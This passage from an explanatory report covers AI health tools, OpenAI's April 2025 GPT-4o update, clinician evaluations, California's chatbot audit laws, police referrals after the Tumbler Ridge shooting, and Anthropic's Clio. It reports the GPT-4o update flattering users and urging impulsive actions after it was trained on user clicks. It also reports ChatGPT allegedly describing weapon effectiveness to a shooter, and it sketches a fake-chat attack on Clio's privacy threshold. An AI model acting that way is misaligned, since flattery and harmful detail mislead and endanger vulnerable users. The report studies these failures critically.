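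Six Kenyan family doctors judged the notes from 2,000 of these visits and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Some benefits might take longer than two weeks to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home.

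The same family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The family doctors thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Doctors in the planted-error experiments accepted too much bad advice, while clinical officers at Penda resisted a lot of good advice. The order of events may explain both, since accepting a draft or keeping a treatment already chosen takes less work than making changes. Asking people for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice may protect them from its mistakes but make them slower to correct their own.

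The coaching could also explain part of the gap between the two studies, because Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool. Their trial also began four days after the first rollout ended. If some officers in the comparison group had used AI Consult that spring, they may have kept habits they learned from it, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

Penda could make most of its fixes without OpenAI, because it controlled the instructions, the thresholds and the training, and could have switched to another company's model. Clinicians who advise OpenAI on mental-health conversations in ChatGPT depend on the company to act on what they find.

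## User ratings and clinicians' judgements in ChatGPT

OpenAI collects judgements of ChatGPT's answers from users, who can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and from clinicians working with the company, who score answers by written criteria. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI gave users' clicks more weight in training. ChatGPT began to flatter people, and the company withdrew the update within days.

### How the clicks entered training

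The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see the problem. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

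OpenAI explained the episode twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training step by step. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

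Adding a signal can reduce the influence of the others. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she will quit her job tomorrow to sell candles. The chatbot could ask about her savings or call her brave. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' clicks | Total with 70% main signal, 30% clicks | Total with 60% main signal, 40% clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about her savings | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
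| Calls her brave | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Moving a tenth of the weight to the clicks gives the flattering answer the highest combined score, although neither signal's scores have changed. OpenAI believes something similar happened. Its early assessment was that its changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the clicks were probably one cause among several.

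Clicks also come too early to capture some harms. The candle seller may click thumbs-up when she gets the answer and regret her decision a month later, but nobody asks her to rate the answer again.

### Four checks before release

OpenAI's reviewers had four chances to stop the update. The model's results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, but none of these tests measured flattery. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide, rather than users who want encouragement for a bad plan.

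The third check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. OpenAI compared their clicks, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence in its favour because the engineers had just trained it on users' approval, which the test measured again.

In the fourth check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers chat with each new version before its release. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically named flattery as the problem. The test results were good, and OpenAI's managers released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

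The testers had noticed and reported the problem and judged it competently, but their feedback did not change the release decision. OpenAI's remedies therefore mostly concern how it decides on releases. Staff must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release, and they can block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when the user trial looks good. The company also added tests for flattery, planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they cannot easily check whether an uneasy tester can now stop a release, because the public never sees a version that OpenAI holds back.

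The designers who sensed the problem specialised in how a model should behave, not in mental health. In the same account, OpenAI acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

### What more than 170 clinicians did

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes the company's Global Physician Network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists, who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with its work on conversations about mental health. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, while others analysed its answers, rated the safety of answers from different models, or gave general advice.

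OpenAI's staff first wrote detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, describing what makes a conversation risky and what makes a reply good or bad. The guides cover three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot at the expense of other people or obligations. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. Engineers then trained the model to follow the guides and measured its answers again.

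In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The intended reply takes his fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests calming exercises and people he could contact. User ratings would be a bad way to teach this reply, because a user with a delusion may well give a thumbs-down to an answer that contradicts it. A psychiatrist can approve the answer because it contradicts the delusion.

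OpenAI reported how common such conversations were and how much the answers had improved after an update on 3 October 2025:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor answers in live use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
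| Fall in poor answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good answers in automated tests, August version and October version | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

Even tiny percentages of ChatGPT's users amount to large numbers of people, which is why Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people". OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rates still held, about 1.35 million users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

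Estimates of something so rare depend heavily on the software that looks for it, because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 100 in a million messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software found nearly all of these but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, counting the flags would overestimate the problem about elevenfold. The company can correct for this if it knows how often the software errs, but somebody has to check, such as the staff who read some flagged conversations. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

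### Who measured the improvement

OpenAI did the measuring itself or chose who did it. It estimated the fall seen in live use from its own traffic. Other language models graded the answers in the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The clinicians came from the company's network.

The clinicians' figures are the most informative, and they show a smaller improvement than the other measures. One might expect a larger one, because the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August version of GPT-5. They may have applied stricter standards than the software or judged harder conversations. It is also possible that the August model handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o had. OpenAI did not publish how often the clinicians faulted GPT-4o's answers, which matters as much as the percentage reductions. If they faulted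 40 of every 100, a 39% fall would still leave about 24 poor answers.

The rise from 27% to 92% in the automated test calls for even more caution. OpenAI built the test from conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An old model will inevitably score badly on questions chosen because of such failures, and almost any model trained to fix them will score much better. The test therefore shows that OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about, but it does not cover faults that nobody had noticed.

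### When two clinicians disagree

The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. This is weaker agreement than the percentages suggest, because some of it would happen by chance. If two doctors each approved 75 of the same 100 answers at random, they would agree on about 63 on average. Agreeing on 74 is therefore less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

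| | Dr B approves | Dr B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A approves | 62 | 13 | 75 |
| Dr A rejects | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far the doctors' agreement exceeded chance, as a share of the most it could have. If each doctor approved 75% of answers at random, both would approve 56.25% of them (0.75 × 0.75) and both would reject 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25), so they would agree on 62.5% by chance. They actually agreed on 74%, which is 11.5 points above chance out of a possible 37.5. Kappa is therefore 11.5 divided by 37.5, or about 0.31.

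OpenAI described its clinicians' agreement as "fair", a term commonly used for a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, but OpenAI gave only percentages, and 74% agreement can correspond to very different kappas. If each doctor approved half of the answers, kappa would be 0.48. If each approved 85%, chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, slightly more than the doctors reached.

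In the example, Dr A rejected 25 answers and Dr B rejected only 12 of them. If an engineer trained the model to avoid all 25, about half of the answers it learned to avoid would be ones Dr B found acceptable. Clearer criteria would probably remove only some of this disagreement. One psychiatrist may want a chatbot to give a crisis number at once, while another may think this ends the conversation too early.

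Although the clinicians' agreement was only fair, their comparison still has value because they scored more than 1,800 answers, and random differences between raters largely cancel out over that many. The raters at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi agreed about as modestly, and their scores still showed a difference between clinicians with and without the AI tool. Low agreement is a bigger problem for a single answer, especially if only one person has judged it.

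### Scores for the models of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI concentrated on risks that build up over a long conversation or across several. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Clinicians advised on when ChatGPT should write these notes, how much earlier context matters and how long the model should consider that context. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May, increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. In long single conversations, they increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to others.

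OpenAI again left out the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 40 safe answers in 100 to 60, or from 60 to 90. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes. A mistaken note about a user's state of mind could affect how the chatbot responds to them in another conversation, and they might never learn why.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. In it, OpenAI claims that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4o. According to the report, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from that model.

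Clinicians had more influence over the benchmark that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests had focused on emergencies, and that the company wanted to cover everyday conversations too. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, more than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries worked on 1,215 synthetic conversations, just over half about non-acute matters. Two experts independently wrote criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them, so disagreements could surface before anyone scored an answer. Each criterion carries between minus 10 and 10 points, depending on clinical importance.

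The researchers also asked 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support what they valued in an answer, but only in non-acute conversations. They concluded that users' views complement clinical judgement but cannot replace it. This division of labour is more sensible than the one of April 2025, because people can tell whether advice about a quarrel with a sister was useful, but few can tell whether a reply has reinforced their own mania.

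OpenAI still chose its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade the answers against the experts' criteria. Diario TI points out that the same company designed the test, selected the grader and published the results. If GPT-5.6 Sol misjudges how urgent a message is when answering, it may also do so when grading. The models in the study still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. OpenAI's October safety page, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes results on the benchmark and on cases that users flagged. A flagged case is better feedback than a click because someone can read it and work out what went wrong.

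### What outsiders found

Independent tests support part of OpenAI's account. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI systems from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, as when someone asked for role-play or creative writing about suicide. Another study, by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends.

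Transluce relied partly on the companies to make its tests realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real users talk to their chatbots, and these two companies and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how the apps differ from the interfaces that outside testers normally use. Anthropic and election researchers later argued about that difference when Claude gave voters wrong deadlines. Few outside testers can get such access, and companies can refuse it.

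In August 2026 OpenAI published its first tests designed specifically for users under 18. Two months later, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, had found failures in five key areas. The group had worked with OpenAI earlier that year. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the two proposed a Californian ballot measure on chatbots together, then dropped it after other child-safety advocates objected to the measure and to the process.

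### The Expert Council and adult mode

Clinicians in the network judge answers, and a smaller council advises OpenAI on what to build. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced this council in October 2025. Its eight members are researchers and other experts on how technology affects people, and their role is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI.

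The news report *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised the council's membership and found that OpenAI at first seemed more interested in discussing benefits to mental health than sensitive topics. The lack of a suicide prevention expert matters even though OpenAI can answer that its physician network includes such specialists and works with the council. The network's clinicians mostly assess how the chatbot answers, and the council is the group that considers whether to offer a feature at all.

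In October 2025, OpenAI planned to let adults opt in to erotic conversations. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that such content would be another form of emotional engagement with the model, and that OpenAI might be trying to win users from companion services such as Replika. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the council unanimously opposed the plan. Members warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly find a way in, and one feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach".

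OpenAI kept working on the feature. Under the plan the Journal described, ChatGPT would not generate pornographic audio, images or video. This restriction removes some of the worst risks but does little about the council's main worry, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone. The worry about children was also supported by evidence that OpenAI's age-checking software at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, which would give those minors access to adult mode.

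OpenAI had never promised to follow the council's advice. When it announced the plan for such a group, it wrote that "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". A reasonable argument for this is that users and courts can hold a company responsible for its product, but not eight advisers. If the advisers could veto products, the company might use their approval to avoid blame for releasing a harmful one. The arrangement's weakness is that the council's advice is private. The public learned of a unanimous objection from a newspaper, whereas Meta's Oversight Board publishes its recommendations and Meta has to respond to them.

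OpenAI seems more willing to take advice that adds a safeguard than advice to give up a product. It says it worked closely with the council and the physician network on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be unsurprising, since OpenAI has much less to lose from adding a notification feature than from giving up a product and its users.

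### Adam's Law

Californian lawmakers decided that people outside the company should check the safeguards for children. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. In *A Victory for Children*, from Sen. Steve Padilla's office, the legislators behind the bill attribute his death to "coaching by ChatGPT". OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health until the facts emerge in court.

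GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of the law, which applies to companies that offer companion chatbots to users in the state. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use such a chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and reduce the risks it finds. By default, a child will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day with the company's chatbots, and only a parent can change these limits. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

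Lawmakers also required each company to let any third party, such as a teacher or therapist, report an incident to it directly, and required the Attorney General to open a channel for consumer complaints by 2028. The text does not require companies to reply to a report or explain what they did about it.

Audits are the law's main check on the company. An independent auditor must examine whether the company has set up and followed the required policies, and how it tested its safeguards. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later, and another must follow every two years. The company must send the Attorney General a summary and publish a shorter one on its website. The full report stays confidential, though the Attorney General can demand a copy for cause and use it in enforcement. Companies with revenue below $500 million, probably including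 many start-ups whose only product is a companion chatbot, are exempt until 2032.

A company must undergo an extra audit before making any substantial modification that its own risk assessment finds would increase the risk to children. This rule would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and might not have called it substantial, and a risk assessment that relied on the good test results would have shown no increased risk. The ban on disproportionate flattery would have been more useful. A company that never tests for flattery will find it hard to prove that it took reasonable measures against it, and prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation.

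Families can also sue, but only if a child suffers actual harm, not over a missing audit. The law also did little to change the advisers' position. A company's risk assessment must describe the experts it consulted about new methods of evaluation, but it need not record that they opposed the product.

### Rules for the auditors

An audit is unreliable if the auditor hopes for a job at the company. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the day before Adam's Law, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct the audits the act covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must not seek or accept work with a company while they are auditing it, and anyone can report their misconduct to the agency. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company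 for 12 months after the audit. According to the summary of the enacted version, the explicit ban applies only during the audit, though a broader rule against conflicts of interest may cover an auditor who already has an understanding with the company.

Lawmakers wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section because the bill moved through the legislature together with AB 1405. One version, for use if AB 1405 failed, required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) still lists that penalty in its digest of the law. But AB 1405 passed, so the other version should apply. It leaves the auditors' conduct to the register's rules, which require a signed statement that the audit followed the act. Getting that statement wrong is less serious than perjury.

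Companies must complete their first child-safety audits by the same day the register has to exist. Unless the agency opens the register early, auditors will do much of the first round in 2028, before they can register.

Newsom also signed SB 813, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the act, companies can choose to have their AI systems assessed for safety risks by independent organisations, which must follow rules on expertise and independence. The governor's office presented the two acts as the nation's first standards of this kind, but an overview by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq (2026) counts California as the third state to adopt such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that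 the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Neither version of the audit section requires a clinician on the audit team. An auditor without one can establish that a crisis protocol exists and that staff followed it, but will struggle to judge whether the chatbot's replies were good. Real conversations would be the best evidence of their quality. When a company has warned a parent of a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, or knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The company must give auditors the documents they reasonably need, but it may forbid copying or note-taking to protect privacy or trade secrets.

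## Privacy when companies learn from users' conversations

Auditors who judge a chatbot's replies from real conversations have to read what people told it in private. Developers routinely face the same problem, because some faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, appear only in real use, and the best evidence of them is in conversations that users expected nobody else to see. Companies that sign the EU code of practice avoid this problem for detection tools by deleting each file after checking it. A chatbot company that deleted every conversation immediately would learn very little about how its chatbot behaves with users.

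Companies have had staff read the conversations that software flags, or have used software to summarise conversations so that staff see only patterns. Privacy regulators have also ordered companies to change their practices.

### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that, by August 2025, software was sending the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others to a small team trained on the company's rules. The team could ban accounts. If it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

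In the middle of a long post about mental health, OpenAI disclosed that staff might read users' chats. Noor Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism reported that people were incensed, which suggests that many had not known this.

OpenAI gave more detail the following spring in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The software flags conversations using classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange in the context of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate. Investigators assess the few escalated cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the hardest. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Reviewers have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential. Users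 can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral to the police, which a user may not know about.

Under its request policy (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. From January to June 2026, it received 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*). In the following three months, it made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative. Unless government requests rose sharply that summer, OpenAI now volunteers information about users more often than governments ask for the content of their chats. OpenAI's staff decide on these referrals themselves, without the judge's approval that a government's demand may need.

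### The account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the messages did not show an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. It said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary call to the police can cause.

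On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, shot dead her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school, five of them students. She wounded about 25 others before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company had not referred the account. Reviewers had examined it and found no "credible and imminent planning". Several months before the letter, the company had loosened its criteria with the help of mental health, behavioural and police experts, so that reviewers no longer expected a user to mention the target, the means and the timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

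The experts had therefore corrected the rule, but OpenAI had already closed Van Rootselaar's case, and nobody reopened it when the criteria changed. Canadian officials later asked the company to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). The ban had not worked either. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

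O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for these measures (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised publicly for not alerting the police. In September the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), and victims' families have filed their own lawsuits.

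Most of these changes concern what OpenAI does about a user, but the model's replies matter too. According to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, ChatGPT reportedly told Van Rootselaar how effective a particular shotgun is in a crowded classroom. A reviewer who asked only whether the user was dangerous would have missed that reply, a fault in the product.

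On 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the flag, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT's replies. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them. Teenagers will not get practical information about weapons, even when their question looks harmless. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence. These limits protect privacy better than referrals do, because they work without anyone reading the conversation.

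### How readily a company should call the police

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police can combine a chat with facts the company does not have. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. Someone who knew this might have read her messages differently from an employee in San Francisco. But a report might not have prevented the attack, since the police already knew a good deal about her and had not foreseen it.

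Civil-liberties lawyers worry about the monitoring that such reports require. Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me", though she found the risk of mass killings hard to dismiss. Her objection applies most strongly to companies that do not yet screen chats. OpenAI already does, so the dispute in its case is about what it should do with the results.

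The other concern is that harmless conversations will be flagged. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, so a low threshold could catch a novelist working out a murder plot. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, said that earlier systems for reporting child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over an apparent threat to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him.

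The size of the trade-off depends on figures OpenAI has not published, so the figures below are invented, except for the total of about 900 million weekly users. Suppose nine of these users are planning an attack in a given week. The software flags eight of them and about 900 other users (one in a million). Reviewers then apply either a strict rule or a loose one.

| Rule | Dangerous users referred each week | Harmless users referred each week | Referrals in 13 weeks | Share that are harmless |
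|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 of 8 | 11 of 900 | 208 | 69% |
| Loose | 7 of 8 | 45 of 900 | 676 | 87% |

The loose rule identifies two more dangerous people a week, but it also sends the police after 34 more harmless ones, or 17 for each additional dangerous person. Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent a school shooting. They might change their minds if armed police arrived at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or if frightened users stopped confiding in a chatbot that might have directed them to help.

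The strict rule in this example produces about as many referrals as OpenAI reported for the third quarter of 2026. A system whose referrals were nearly all justified could produce the same number, so the total does not measure accuracy. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not publish how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

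To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A court released the man on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested in June, before the quarter that OpenAI was describing. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's answers. If the lawyer is right about the missing answers, investigators could not tell whether the man had raised the subject himself or followed the chatbot's lead.

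OpenAI cannot judge whether its threshold is right unless the police report back on what they found. The contacts O'Leary promised are for sending information to the Canadian police quickly, and her letter does not mention receiving any from them. The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is supposed to cover how well the safeguards work, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates.

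Privacy specialists joined this arrangement late. The experts O'Leary credited with the new criteria worked in mental health, behaviour and policing. OpenAI listed civil-liberties experts among its advisers in April 2026, after the shooting, when politicians were already pressing it to refer more people.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a tool, Clio, to show what large numbers of people do with its chatbot, Claude, without staff having to read their conversations. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without revealing who they are. Because Clio is designed not to single anyone out, it cannot replace OpenAI's reviewers.

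Suppose a woman gives Claude her name and address and asks for a letter to her landlord about mould, which is making her son's asthma worse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, describes how the tool would process her chat:

1. **Extracting attributes.** A language model notes features of the chat, called facets, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out personal information, so the facet might read "write a letter to a landlord about mould".
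2. **Clustering.** Software groups similar facets. Hers might join several hundred other complaints to landlords.
3. **Describing and filtering.** Each group gets a summary. Clio drops groups that contain few chats or few users, for example fewer than 50 chats.
4. **Checking for privacy.** A language model grades each summary from 1, for one that contains names or places, to 5, for one with only general details.

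The full version also arranges the groups into a hierarchy that is easier to browse.

Later steps can make up for failures in earlier ones. If the first model leaves the woman's address in the facet, a summary of several hundred letters is unlikely to repeat it, and if it does, the last model may detect it. But none of the steps sets a mathematical limit on what a summary can reveal. A model can also miss a description that identifies someone without naming them, such as "the only doctor on the island asks about her divorce".

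Developers can test such protections by planting invented names in artificial chats and looking for them in the summaries. This finds accidental leaks but not deliberate attacks, which are the subject of *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights*. The minimum group size is an obvious target, because it protects people only if the other chats in the group are genuine. Someone who knew that the woman had written about mould and asthma could submit dozens of similar chats, hoping that the software would group hers with them. If it did, the summary would describe only her chat and the attacker's fake ones. Requiring a minimum number of users makes this harder, because the attacker needs many accounts.

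Accuracy requires a separate test. A developer can write artificial conversations on known topics, run them through the tool and check whether its groups match the true mix of topics. If 5% of the artificial conversations are about housing and the tool reports 9%, it is misplacing some of them. Even a tool that passes may do worse on real conversations, which move between subjects.

### What the summaries miss

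Dropping small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides those problems from the company. If a developer ran a million chats through Clio with a minimum group size of 50 chats, a problem would have to occur in at least one chat in 20,000 to appear. At the rate OpenAI estimated for signs of psychosis or mania, a million chats would contain about 100 such cases. If the software split them into three groups by what the users were asking for, each group would have about 33 chats and all three would be dropped.

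A facet that describes the user's request also doesn't show whether the answer was good. If Claude told the woman the wrong deadline for a complaint, the facet would still describe an ordinary letter to a landlord. Clio could show a developer that many people ask about housing, and the developer could write its own test questions and pay a housing lawyer to grade the answers. This could reveal errors like the wrong deadline without anyone reading a tenant's chat.

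Anthropic first used Clio for broad analysis of this kind, such as listing the most common tasks on Claude's website and comparing users who write in different languages. By 2026, developers were also sharing anonymised information about real use with outside testers such as Transluce. OpenAI says its Community Safety Report will include anonymised examples of violence-related harm.

Clio's designers built privacy protections into the tool, so they considered privacy before staff saw any results. *CLIOPATRA* appeared fifteen months after Anthropic described Clio, by which time a successful attack could have affected real users.

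### Italy's case against ChatGPT

A user whose conversation ends up in a Clio group may still object to the company learning from it at all. Whether the company may do so is a question for privacy law, one that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, pursued early.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts that on 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's public release, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was investigating by 30 March, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. It imposed an immediate temporary limitation that amounted to an emergency ban. ChatGPT later returned to Italy, but the Garante had also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign, and whether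 it did became part of the next dispute.

In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, and it announced the fine that December. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, lists what the authority alleged:

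- OpenAI had not notified the authority of the March 2023 breach.
- It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began.
- Its privacy policy did not explain enough to users.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign ordered earlier.

A privacy specialist could have raised two of these failings, the missing legal basis and the missing age checks, before ChatGPT's release. The authority could raise them only after the release, and it acted within days of a leak.

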